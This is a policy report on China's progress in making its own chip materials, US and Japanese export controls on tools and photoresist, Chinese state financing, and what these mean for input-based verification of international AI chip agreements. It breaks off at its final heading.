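# China's domestic semiconductor materials and the verification of AI chip agreements

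## What a chip factory consumes and why its suppliers matter for verification

Semiconductor materials are the substances a chip factory, or fab, uses up or builds into its products: silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings, gases, acids, polishing liquids, metals, and the patterned plates that carry a chip's design. Fabs in China have long bought many of these materials from Japan, the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese firms are now replacing the imports, quickly for some materials and hardly at all for others.

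This replacement matters for arms control as well as trade. Large AI systems run on advanced chips, and some proposals for international agreements on AI would count or limit those chips. A government that signed such an agreement would want to know whether another party was making chips in secret. One way to find out is to monitor what fabs buy, which is easiest when the sellers are in other countries.

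### One wafer through the fab

The process starts with the wafer. A furnace forms a cylinder of very pure silicon, which a wafer maker cuts into thin discs. Nearly all advanced production uses discs 300 mm across. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), a study by Khan, Mann and Peterson at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that these discs served 99.7 percent of the world's fab capacity for nodes of 45 nanometres (nm) and below. A node is a generation of chip process. Node names such as 28 nm or 7 nm no longer measure any feature of the chip, but smaller numbers still mean newer processes. Logic processes of about 14 nm and below, and memory of comparable difficulty, count as advanced.

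The fab then builds the chip on the wafer in layers, sometimes dozens. For each layer, a deposition tool first adds a thin film. In chemical vapour deposition, the film comes from a precursor, a chemical that reacts or decomposes at the wafer surface and leaves a solid behind. In sputtering, argon ions strike a block of metal called a target and knock off atoms, which settle on the wafer. This wears the target away, so the fab has to keep buying new targets.

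Next the fab coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically under light. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries a circuit pattern, and a developer solution washes away the parts of the resist that the light has made soluble. (Some resists instead lose the parts that stayed dark.) Finer patterns generally require shorter wavelengths. Most machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at 248 or 193 nm. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each resist suits one kind of light, so a fab that uses several kinds must stock several resists. Unlike the fab's other supplies, the same mask is used on many wafers, and each mask belongs to one chip design, so mask orders follow the number of designs more closely than the number of chips.

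With the pattern open in the resist, the fab etches the film underneath, using gas (dry etching) or liquid (wet etching). Hot phosphoric acid, for example, removes silicon nitride. At some layers an ion implanter embeds foreign atoms in the silicon instead, to change how it conducts. The leftover resist and debris then have to come off, and each kind of dirt needs its own chemistry. Alliance Chemical's *Chemicals for semiconductor and electronics manufacturing*, a supplier's guide, lists the usual mixtures:

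- sulfuric acid with hydrogen peroxide, which strips heavy organic residue
- ammonium hydroxide with hydrogen peroxide, which lifts particles
- hydrochloric acid with hydrogen peroxide, which removes metal ions
- isopropyl alcohol as a final rinse, which carries off the water and evaporates clean.

The last step is chemical mechanical planarization (CMP). A rotating head presses the wafer against a polishing pad wet with slurry until the surface is flat enough for the next exposure. The fab then deposits another film and repeats the cycle.

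An advanced chip goes through hundreds of such steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. *Purer than pure* (2025), a study of the industry's raw materials, estimates that chipmaking now requires over 85 percent of the non-radioactive elements in the periodic table.

Unlike machines, materials are used up in production, which matters a great deal for verification. An EUV machine can cost nearly $400 million, but a fab buys it once and runs it for years. To keep working, the fab must keep buying wafers, resist, acid and slurry, roughly in proportion to its output. A stockpile can delay the next order, though some chemicals do not keep for long.

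### The size of the market

Worldwide sales of semiconductor materials were $73.2 billion in 2025, up 6.8 percent from 2024, according to SEMI (2026), the trade association of the chip supply industry. Fab materials made up $45.8 billion of that, about 63 percent. The other $27.4 billion was spent on packaging materials, such as the substrates and bonding wire that connect a finished chip to the rest of a device.

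Taiwan was the largest buyer, at $21.7 billion. China, by which SEMI means the mainland, came second at $15.6 billion, about 21 percent of the world total, and South Korea was third at $11.2 billion. China's spending grew by a double-digit percentage.

That $15.6 billion covers packaging as well as fabs. If China's spending divided as the world's does, a little under $10 billion would be for fab materials. The true figure may well be lower, because packaging is a large part of the Chinese industry. Khan and colleagues rated assembly, testing and packaging among China's strongest segments. The total also includes purchases by foreign companies' plants on the mainland. An inspector would need quantities in wafers, litres and kilograms, and spending is only a loose guide to those because prices change. Higher gold prices, for instance, helped push up world sales of bonding wire in 2025.

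### Purity, and what one bad batch can do

Even the right chemical can be useless to a fab if it contains impurities. Traces of metal cause defects and lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppliers therefore quote impurities in parts per billion (ppb) and parts per trillion (ppt). One ppb by weight is a milligram in a tonne. One ppt is a thousandth of that, or one gram in a million tonnes.

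Sellers of liquid chemicals often advertise five grades, G1 to G5. The limits in Aladdin's *Specifications, Grading and Purity*, a reagent vendor's guide, apply to each metal separately rather than to all metals together:

| Grade | Limit for each metal | Amount in one tonne of chemical |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1,000 ppb | 1 gram |
| G2 | 10 ppb | 10 milligrams |
| G3 | 1 ppb | 1 milligram |
| G4 | 0.1 ppb (100 ppt) | 0.1 milligram |
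| G5 | 0.01 ppb (10 ppt) | 0.01 milligram |

A purity figure leaves out a lot about a chemical. Solvay's *Electronic Wet Chemicals* (2018) lists a Grade 2 hydrofluoric acid that can contain up to 10 ppb of each of 21 elements, from aluminium to zinc, but up to 5,000 ppb of chloride. Particles, residues and the container also matter, so two products with the same grade can behave differently in the same fab.

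Standards have tightened as chips have shrunk. SEMI also sorts process chemicals into lettered tiers, and *Purer than pure* matches Tiers A to C to feature sizes from 1.2 micrometres down to 90 nm, with Tier D and above for anything finer. For sulfuric acid, the limit on metal falls tenfold between Tier C and Tier D, from 100 ppt to 10 ppt, according to the laboratory instrument maker PerkinElmer. A new supplier has to learn to measure metal at 10 ppt as well as to purify the acid to that level, and measurement is difficult because the acid is viscous and corrosive enough to damage the instrument.

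Failures are expensive partly because they show up late. In January 2019 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC found that a batch of photoresist had been damaging wafers on its 12 and 16 nm lines. The supplier had treated one component of the resist abnormally, which created a foreign polymer (TSMC, 2019). The problem went unnoticed until yields fell, and by then many more wafers had gone through the same step. TSMC expected the incident to cut that quarter's revenue by about $550 million, though it planned to make up the scrapped wafers in the next quarter. Its 2019 annual report recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion from the incident. Press reports put the damage at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers, but AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* notes that TSMC never confirmed either number.

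Three years later, a contaminated material disrupted two Japanese flash-memory sites at once: Yokkaichi and Kitakami, which Western Digital operated with Kioxia. Western Digital (2022) first estimated that at least 6.5 exabytes of storage were lost (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and raised the estimate to about 7 a few weeks later.

These losses are enormous compared with the price of the materials. Khan and colleagues estimate that wafers and all other fab materials together contributed less than 7 percent of the value of the chip supply chain in 2019. A fab that switches to a cheaper resist saves a very small share of its costs and puts whole production lines at risk. Without outside pressure, most fabs have good reason to stay with the supplier they know.

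### The localization rate

The usual measure of China's progress is the localization rate, the share of Chinese demand for a material that Chinese suppliers meet:

localization rate = demand met by Chinese suppliers ÷ total Chinese demand

If fabs in China need 100 tonnes of an acid and Chinese firms supply 40, the self-sufficiency rate is 40 percent. That rate depends on what counts as Chinese demand and who counts as a Chinese supplier. Chinese demand can mean demand from every fab in China or only from fabs owned by Chinese companies. A Chinese supplier can be a firm headquartered in China or any firm with a plant there.

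Older figures for wafers show how widely the results can differ. Khan and colleagues calculated from 2018 capacity data that Chinese producers made 12 percent of the wafers for Chinese-headquartered 300 mm fabs. Including foreign-owned fabs in China would have increased the demand figure and lowered the rate. The same study put Chinese firms' share of the world market for 300 mm wafers at less than 1 percent, a market share that readers can easily mistake for a localization rate. Published rates for the same material still conflict, partly because of such differences in what is measured.

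A domestic supply rate also averages over products that are easy to make and products that are hard to make. Chinese firms could supply most of the country's photoresist by volume while its advanced fabs still imported all the photoresist for their finest layers.

### Watching the inputs

Input-based verification means checking for undeclared chip production by tracking sales and shipments of the materials fabs consume. A country under such an agreement would declare its fabs and their wafer starts, the number of wafers each fab begins to process in a month. Inspectors could check the declaration on site, through the fab visits that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes or the inventory audits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Suppliers outside the country would report what they had sold, how much, and to whom,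 and inspectors would compare the two records. Suppose a fab declares 30,000 wafer starts a month while foreign wafer makers report shipping it 45,000 wafers. Some of the gap may be innocent, since fabs use up test wafers and build up stock, but 15,000 a month would need a good explanation. Inspectors could also check deliveries of resist, gas and slurry, because the amount of each that a fab uses is roughly proportional to the number of wafers it processes.

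A secret fab has no declaration to check, so inspectors would have to start from suppliers' sales. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a scheme in which inspectors monitor fab suppliers for undeclared purchases of materials or machines, while governments use satellites and other intelligence to look for hidden construction. The warning sign would be a purchase without a declared buyer, such as a regular order for advanced photoresist placed by a trading company that runs no fab. Such an order is weak evidence by itself, because the company may be reselling to a declared customer, but inspectors could follow it up with a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a particular suspicious site.

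Nuclear inspectors have used trade records similarly. Baker recounts that Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency it had bought a material for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related imports and get approval for them. However, trade records were never the main source. In three of the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Purchases of chip materials would likewise be one of several sources of suspicion.

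A foreign supplier's records are valuable because the inspected government does not control them. The chip industry produces many such records, since a chip may cross borders 70 or more times before it reaches the customer, according to Khan and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls production monitoring feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar view but notes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. When a Chinese resist maker sells to a Chinese fab, there is no customs form or foreign invoice. Input-based verification then depends on production and purchase figures that both come from the inspected country, and a government prepared to hide a fab could hide its deliveries too.

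National localization rates are a poor guide to whether a secret fab would leave a trail for inspectors. A fab cannot run without every essential material, so even one import that nobody in China can replace would leave a trail, at least until the fab had stockpiled enough of it. The trail disappears only with a complete domestic set, meaning Chinese-made versions of every material the fab needs, in the quality and volume it needs. China could have high localization rates for most materials and still lack such a set. It could also have one while national rates were low, because a secret fab would need only enough material for itself.

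## Why export controls targeted chipmaking tools and largely spared materials

Inspectors could monitor China's imports of chip materials only while those imports continue, which they do partly because foreign governments allow them. Since 2022 the United States and Japan have restricted dozens of kinds of chipmaking machine but have written very few rules about the wafers, chemicals and gases those machines use, though one US clause covers materials of every kind and Japan already controlled a few.

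### The US rules

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive goods, issued its first broad rule on Chinese chipmaking in October 2022. Part of the rule added machines, mainly for depositing metal films, to the list of goods that need a licence for China. Under another part, the end-use clause, an exporter needs a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, whether sulfuric acid or an etching machine, if it knows the item will help develop or make chips at a Chinese plant with an advanced line. A line counts as advanced if it makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory at 18 nm half-pitch or below, or NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers.

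A narrower version of the rule applies when the exporter does not know what the plant makes. It covers only goods in the semiconductor part of the US control list, but these include materials. One old entry covers positive resists for wavelengths between 193 and 370 nm, which include the ordinary resists for i-line, KrF and ArF light (365, 248 and 193 nm). A US resist maker therefore cannot avoid the rule by not asking what its Chinese customer produces.

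The October 2023 rule extended the controls to more machines and more countries and kept the end-use clause. In December 2024 the bureau added 24 kinds of tool, three kinds of software and high-bandwidth memory, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List. The new tool entries are very specific. One, quoted by the Japanese trade-control association CISTEC (2026), covers machines that use certain light or electron sources to inspect patterned wafers of 300 mm or more for defects of 21 nm or smaller. The December rule added no similar entries for slurries, acids or blank wafers.

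US jurisdiction is the main limit on the end-use clause. It covers goods made in the United States, American goods abroad, and foreign goods with enough American content or a close enough tie to particular American technology. A resist that a Japanese company makes in Japan from Japanese ingredients usually falls outside it. The December 2024 rule extended US reach over tools made abroad, but did not do the same for materials. (US companies cannot get round the clause by shipping from a foreign plant, because a separate provision restricts what US persons can supply to advanced Chinese fabs.)

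The United States in effect restricted its own materials when they were bound for advanced fabs, but it left most supplies to older fabs and nearly all materials sold by foreign companies unrestricted. This makes Japan's rules more important, especially for photoresist.

### Japan's rules

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 categories of equipment to its control list, effective 23 July 2023. According to Abachy, a semiconductor trade site, they cover cleaning, film formation, heat treatment, exposure, etching and inspection. The amendment does not name China, but exporters need separate licences to ship the equipment to China.

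Tools suit this kind of rule because their performance can be written as a number. CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置* (2026), a guide to Japan's lithography entries, gives the test for scanners. The basic entry catches any scanner with a light source below 193 nm, and any other scanner for which

0.35 × wavelength in nm ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. An immersion scanner with 193 nm light and a numerical aperture of 1.35 has a calculated resolution of about 50 nm, so the basic entry does not cover it and Japan needs a separate entry to control it.

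Japan published a second round of additions in April 2025, which took effect on 28 May. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025), the ministry's outline of the changes, again lists mostly tools, including machines for plasma doping, laser annealing, overlay measurement and cleaning with supercritical carbon dioxide. The additions a fab might count as materials are EUV masks and isotope-separated silicon and germanium. The silicon and germanium matter chiefly for quantum computing. The outline lists no ordinary wafers, slurries, acids or process gases among the additions.

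Resists, masks and mask blanks were already on the list, and METI made them slightly easier to export. It relaxed the conditions for a "specific bulk licence", which lets an exporter ship repeatedly to a regular customer without applying each time.

Japan follows the shared list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on dual-use goods. The list covers EUV resists and positive resists optimized for light *below* 193 nm. ArF resist, which Chinese fabs use for their finest layers, works at exactly 193 nm, so the list does not cover it. This affects verification as well as trade, because a licensing office has a record of who buys EUV resist, but the only records of who buys ArF resist may be the suppliers' own.

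### Do the usual explanations hold up?

The rules do not explain why materials got so little attention. Analysts and industry offer several reasons, but most fit some materials much better than others.

One possible explanation for sparing materials is that too many companies make them. A control fails if the buyer can turn to a supplier in a country that has not joined it. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) advised governments to restrict an item only if every producing country took part and China could not make it. He identified two materials that met these conditions, photomasks and photoresists, and urged the United States and its allies to control the advanced versions of both. The availability of other suppliers may therefore explain why governments left common acids and gases alone, but it cannot explain why they did the same with ArF resist, for which China depends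 almost entirely on Japan.

Materials are also used to make older chips. Khan thought this manageable for masks and resists, because a rule can single out the ones that advanced nodes need. That works well for EUV resist, but losing it would have little effect on China, because the Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country. A ban on ArF resist would hurt China but would be far too broad, because ArF resists are used at nodes from 65 nm down to 7 nm, and the ban would stop production of car chips along with AI chips. A government could restrict sales by customer instead, as the US end-use clause does, but it would then have to trust a company that runs both old and new lines to use the resist only on the permitted ones.

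Materials are also easier to divert than machines. Khan knew of no case of diverted chipmaking equipment in China. The machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the vendor's help to install. A trading company can reroute chemicals much more easily. This argument is strong for sputtering targets, which keep for years, but weaker for resist. Published shelf lives for resist run from three to twelve months, so a smuggler would need to keep delivering fresh batches of exactly the right product.

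Lost revenue is a weaker explanation for sparing materials than it seems. Japan's five largest toolmakers sold 1.47 trillion yen ($9.19 billion) of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*, a Vietnamese news report, cites a Frost & Sullivan estimate that the whole Chinese photoresist market was worth about $1.05 billion in 2025. A trade expert at the Japan-China Economic Association gives a higher estimate of 12.3 billion yuan, which is still a small fraction of the tool sales. A ban might badly hurt a single resist maker, but Japan had already put a much larger business at risk by restricting tools.

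Another fear is that a ban would teach China to do without imports. A Chinese analyst, Ma Jihua, told Global Times that this had already happened with tools, and that Japan's curbs were backfiring. The Nikkei report gave a slightly different explanation, attributing the fall in Japanese sales to Beijing's promotion of its own industry. Governments restricted tools despite this risk, but it may be greater for materials. Fabs are usually reluctant to test a new resist. A ban would end that reluctance overnight and give Chinese resist makers what they need most, which is access to production lines.

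A stronger explanation seems to be that fabs must constantly rebuy materials. A tool ban mainly stops fabs from expanding. Khan compared photoresist to a printer's ink cartridge, since existing fabs soon lose capacity if the supply is cut off. A materials ban is therefore much harsher, and goes further than a government needs to if it only wants to stop new advanced fabs.

Japan can also hold back a ban on resist exports as a threat for as long as China lacks a replacement, because a Chinese fab cannot store years of resist. A government that delays a tool ban loses much of its effect, since fabs can buy machines before it starts. No official has given this as the reason for holding back, but it fits what Japan has done better than the revenue argument does.

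### Japan's curbs on South Korea

Japan tried a milder version on South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese firms in the Second World War, it tightened exports of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; photoresist; and fluorinated polyimide, used mainly in displays. The Taipei Times reported a month later that Japan supplied about 70 percent or more of the world's needs for each. Japan required suppliers that had shipped under bulk licences to apply for individual ones, but it did not ban the exports. The photoresist rule covered only the listed kinds, which in practice meant EUV, so exports of ArF and KrF resists continued.

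Korean firms started looking for replacements within weeks. Samsung stepped up tests of non-Japanese hydrogen fluoride and resist. The Korean chemical maker Soulbrain was already building a plant meant to make hydrogen fluoride as pure as Japan's, and the government sped up its paperwork. In January 2020 the South Korean industry ministry announced that Soulbrain could mass-produce the high-purity acid.

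Resist was harder to replace. Another Korean firm, Dongjin Semichem, already sold Samsung resist for coarser patterns, but in 2019 only three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, supplied high-quality EUV resist. Tokyo Ohka said developing a new resist took up to two years. When Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023, Korean chipmakers still bought most of their advanced resist from Japanese firms.

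The case supports the fear of substitution, but only for the simpler chemical. It also shows that controls can affect orders for materials they don't cover. Korean chipmakers asked Japanese suppliers to deliver silicon wafers and polishing slurries early, though Japan had not restricted either. If Chinese fabs expected a ban or an inspection regime, they would probably do the same, and an inspector would then see a burst of orders followed by a misleading lull.

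Japan's 2019 curbs on exports to South Korea are weak evidence of how a Chinese fab would cope with a real embargo. South Korea could turn to American and European suppliers, which might have to refuse an advanced Chinese fab. Japan also kept approving shipments to South Korea, so Korean firms were never cut off completely.

### Did Japan cut off China's photoresist?

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Relations between the two countries soured immediately, and within two weeks posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist to China. Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, not photoresist, and that Mitsubishi Chemical sells a raw material for photoresist. The rumour seems to have begun with stock speculators.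 Shares of one Chinese company labelled a "photoresist concept" stock rose 46.5 percent in four trading days.

A more plausible version followed in December. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. The same report cited industry sources who gave another explanation, that Shin-Etsu was short of capacity for KrF resist and had limited supplies to smaller Chinese customers. Both accounts could be true without a government order. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said as far as he knew there had been no such change in trade controls, according to a Reuters report carried by 自由財經, a Taiwanese business outlet.

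China's retaliation, by contrast, is well documented. In January 2026 it restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan, including rare earths. 自由財經 describes this as a total ban, but it was probably narrower, because China later restricted individual companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China restricts exports to 40 Japanese entities with ties to military* (2026), on 24 February China barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organizations, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It put another 20, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list, which requires Chinese exporters to apply for a licence for each sale to them and promise that the goods will not reach Japan's military. China added 40 more names in a second round in June, and in September it put provisional duties on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas for depositing films. If Japan were keeping a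 cutoff of resist exports in reserve as a threat, it had good reason to use it during these months.

According to Asia Times, a NetEase article of 22 June 2026 claimed that Tokyo Ohka, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped taking new orders for ArF and EUV resist and had trimmed KrF orders. The article put China's resist imports from Japan at 111.3 tons in the first quarter of 2026, down about 95 percent from 2,200 tons a year earlier, and imports of high-end resist in the second quarter at zero. Neither the Japanese government nor the four companies confirmed a coordinated halt. The second-quarter figure is suspect because the quarter still had eight days to run. The first-quarter fall is also hard to reconcile with the lack of any named fab cutting production. Resist has a limited shelf life, so after losses on that scale, fabs should have been making cuts by early summer.

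By contrast, the Báo Mới report from November 2026 says that Japan amended its Export Trade Control Order a year earlier to require case-by-case licences for advanced resists, including ArF and EUV, and that reviews now take 90 days instead of 30. It also quotes Li Yang, an analyst at the Shanghai brokerage Sinolink Securities, as saying that about 110 Chinese semiconductor firms face closer scrutiny.

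Japan did amend the order in November 2025, but METI's texts do not match this account. The ministry's English notice, *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025), lists three additions: peptide synthesizers, certain metal powders, and modules containing programmable logic chips. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), a set of slides that goes through the changes item by item, has no entry for photoresist and no change in review times. A later amendment does not appear to have added photoresist either, since TIMEWELL, a vendor of export-compliance software, reports that a cabinet order of June 2026 left the list of controlled items unchanged.

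Two real changes may lie behind the rumours. METI's April 2025 amendment moved some goods from general bulk licences to the stricter specific ones, but let exporters keep the old treatment until 28 November 2025, ten days after the rumours began. The outline does not name the goods. If they included listed resists, some exporters would have faced new paperwork that month, though ArF resist should not have been affected.

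Japan also changed its rules on buyers. In October 2025 it widened its "catch-all" rule, which can require a licence for goods that are not on the control list if they might help make weapons. Exporters check customers against METI's list of foreign end users, which was expanded to 835 organizations in 15 countries and regions (METI, *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました*, 2025). Supplying a listed organization is still allowed, but it requires a licence unless the goods are clearly not for weapons. Li's figure of 110 probably comes from an earlier version of the list, since Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* gave about 110 as the number of Chinese companies, research institutes and other bodies on it in early 2025. Under the wider rule, a shipment of ArF resist to a listed Chinese fab could well need its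 own licence.

Japan has most likely not restricted ArF resist as a product, though some shipments may now face checks because of who is buying, and some suppliers may have cut deliveries for their own reasons. Li's account of a 90-day review for ArF resist still conflicts with METI's published amendments.

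## State targets and financing for Chinese materials makers

Because Japan and the United States still allow most chip materials to be exported to China, Chinese suppliers have to win orders from fabs that can buy the foreign product instead. The Chinese state helps these suppliers with research grants, tax relief, share purchases and pressure on buyers. Fabs and toolmakers also receive state help, and the largest known sums have gone to them.

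### The targets

Beijing's best-known targets are for chips and chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a Washington think tank analysis, the national programme that began in 2014 and 2015 has received an estimated $150 billion of public money. It aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30 percent. Shanghai Sinyang's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), the annual report of a Chinese maker of chip chemicals, gives the target as 50 percent, which China also missed. Chinese equipment makers did better, with about 35 percent of their home market in 2025 against a target of 30 percent.

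Targets for materials are more scattered. Beijing reportedly wants Chinese firms to supply 70 percent of the country's silicon wafers. In January 2026 Zhejiang province included photoresists, specialty gases and high-purity sputtering targets in its goals for the next five years.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and running to 2030, is vaguer. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society highlights the plan's call for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies". He thinks the plan aims to strengthen the whole chip ecosystem rather than hit one capacity figure. He singles out processors, optoelectronic devices and software. A resist maker could reasonably claim to work on a core technology too, but that is a weak basis for expecting funding.

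The plan's provisions on research may help materials firms more. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains in the same forum that state universities and institutes produce a far larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies struggle to turn these breakthroughs into products. The plan offers companies more influence over state-funded research and easier access to the results, though Murphy finds few specifics in it.

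In late 2025, the chemical maker Sinophorus acquired technology for making photo-initiators, which are ingredients of photoresist, in a deal worth more than 46 million yuan ($6.4 million), Cheng (2026) reported in the China Daily article *Beef up policy support for chip materials*. Li Shaoping, who chairs Sinophorus and sits in China's legislature, the National People's Congress, puts China's reliance on imported photo-initiators at more than 95 percent. His laboratory spent three years learning to make and purify them before the acquisition.

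### Grants, tax relief and pressure on buyers

Some research grants come from the "02" project, a national programme for chipmaking equipment and processes named for its number on a list of major science projects. The programme pays companies to develop particular products. Sinyang has taken on several 02 projects. It chooses its research topics partly to fit national programmes and adds its own money to the grants.

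A Chinese company can, in effect, deduct its research costs from its taxable profit twice, so its tax relief grows with its own spending. Sinyang spent 269 million yuan on research in 2025 and pays tax at 15 percent, so the second deduction was worth about 40 million yuan. The company also claimed an extra credit against value-added tax.

Local governments also contribute, sometimes in small amounts. A development zone in Hefei gave Sinyang's plant there 2.38 million yuan, which the company appears to be spreading over 30 years in its accounts.

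None of this compensates a fab if a new material ruins its wafers, but a central government scheme that began in 2017 addresses that risk. The maker of a new material on the scheme's list insures its first customers against quality failures, and the government refunds part of the premium. An insurance policy would need a very high payout limit to cover an accident like TSMC's bad batch of resist in 2019, so insurance alone is unlikely to persuade an advanced fab to switch.

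The government can also pressure buyers. Officials have reportedly told Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and chipmaking tools even when foreign ones are more advanced, according to CSIS. If officials told fabs to do the same for photoresist or polishing slurry, that could help a supplier more than a grant, because it would give the supplier a customer. The fab would still have to test the product on its own production lines before using it.

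### The Big Fund and the stock market

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, works on a much larger scale and buys shares in companies. When it invests in a materials maker, the company gets cash for research or a new plant, and the state becomes a part-owner.

The fund has had three phases. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) puts the first, from 2014, at about 130 billion yuan and the second, from 2019, at about 200 billion. The third, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), according to Caixin Global (2024). That is about as much as the first two combined. The finance ministry holds the biggest stake, alongside state banks and investment firms linked to local governments (Fortune, 2024).

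Fabs were the second phase's main priority. Its largest single investment was $1.5 billion (10.7 billion yuan) in SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The first two phases each hold 11 to 12 percent of the flash-memory maker YMTC. These investments help materials makers indirectly, since new fabs need supplies, and they make the state a part-owner of some of the materials makers' most important customers.

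When the fund's third phase began, the brokerage CITIC Securities expected manufacturing to remain the largest recipient, and equipment and materials to get more support than before. By August 2026 the fund had turned away from fabs for older chips, according to the Chinese outlet ijiwei, cited by TrendForce. It was most active in equipment and materials, where Guotou Jixin managed its investments.

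That heading combines two industries, and TrendForce gives no separate figure for materials. One of the leading deals put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which makes equipment for bonding and stacking chips. Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending* also described the fund's third phase as mainly for toolmakers. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), published in the US policy journal *American Affairs*, ranks localizing equipment first among Beijing's priorities.

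The Big Fund has also been slow to pay out. Corruption investigations into former executives forced a reset of the fund, and officials have remained cautious. *Innovation under Pressure* also describes a rivalry between the industry ministry, which oversees the fund and wants to support many firms, and the state planning agency, which backs a system centred on Huawei.

The planning agency's own National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, launched in late 2025, may eventually mobilize up to 1 trillion yuan. It is meant to make small, early investments and wait 15 to 20 years for results. That could suit materials well, since they can be slow to develop. Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine, reports that Sinyang began working on photoresist around 2016, yet its resist sales are still modest and mostly for KrF machines, which print older chips.

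Share listings provide another source of capital. Shanghai's STAR Market has a listing standard with no profit threshold, though regulators let only chosen industries use it. In June 2026 the AI chip designer Enflame and the chipmaker CanSemi, which together plan to raise 13.5 billion yuan, both cleared reviews for stock market listings, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026). Materials firms listed on the STAR Market include the wafer maker National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG), in which Sinyang owns shares.

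### Sinyang's accounts

Sinyang had sales of 1.94 billion yuan in 2025. More than three quarters came from chip materials and most of the rest from industrial coatings. Its main chip products are plating, cleaning and etching chemicals. The table shows the state support traceable in Sinyang's 2025 accounts.

| Support in 2025 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Photoresist grants | 11.0 |
| Grants for cleaning fluids, etchants and slurries | 12.2 |
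| General support from government budgets | 12.9 |
| Laboratory grant and other items | 4.8 |
| Extra credit against value-added tax | 21.0 |
| Tax saved by the second deduction of research costs | 40.3 |
| Total | 102.2 |

The total equals 38 percent of Sinyang's research spending, and tax relief makes up 60 percent of that total. Grants rose from 22 million yuan in 2023 to 41 million in 2025.

The photoresist figure of 11 million yuan, which Toyo Keizai reported in Japan, covers two projects. Sinyang booked 6 million yuan for a dry ArF resist, which is exposed without water between the lens and the wafer. The other 5 million came from an older grant for i-line, KrF and ArF resists, which Sinyang had already received and was gradually entering in its accounts. New photoresist money in 2025 was therefore probably closer to 6 million yuan than 11 million. Meanwhile, a Sinyang subsidiary for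 lithography materials had no revenue and lost 20 million yuan.

In 2025 Sinyang sold some of its shareholdings, mainly in NSIG, at an after-tax gain of 251 million yuan. That was 23 times its photoresist grants and almost as much as its whole research budget. The company recorded the gain directly in its reserves, so it does not appear in the year's profit. The NSIG shares it still held at the end of the year had cost about 422 million yuan and were worth 2.41 billion, about a third of its total assets.

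Sinyang also borrowed more from banks, with its short-term loans rising from 157 million to 445 million yuan in 2025. Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that by March 2026 some large Chinese banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent, so loans may become easier to get. Unlike a grant, a loan has to be repaid even if the company's product fails.

Equipment makers seem to receive much more state money than materials makers. The Big Fund invested 450 million yuan in Tuojing Jianke, which is 11 times all the grants Sinyang booked in 2025 and about 41 times Sinyang's photoresist grants. The comparison is rough because the Big Fund's investment, unlike a grant, buys shares.

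### Faster progress or duplicated capacity

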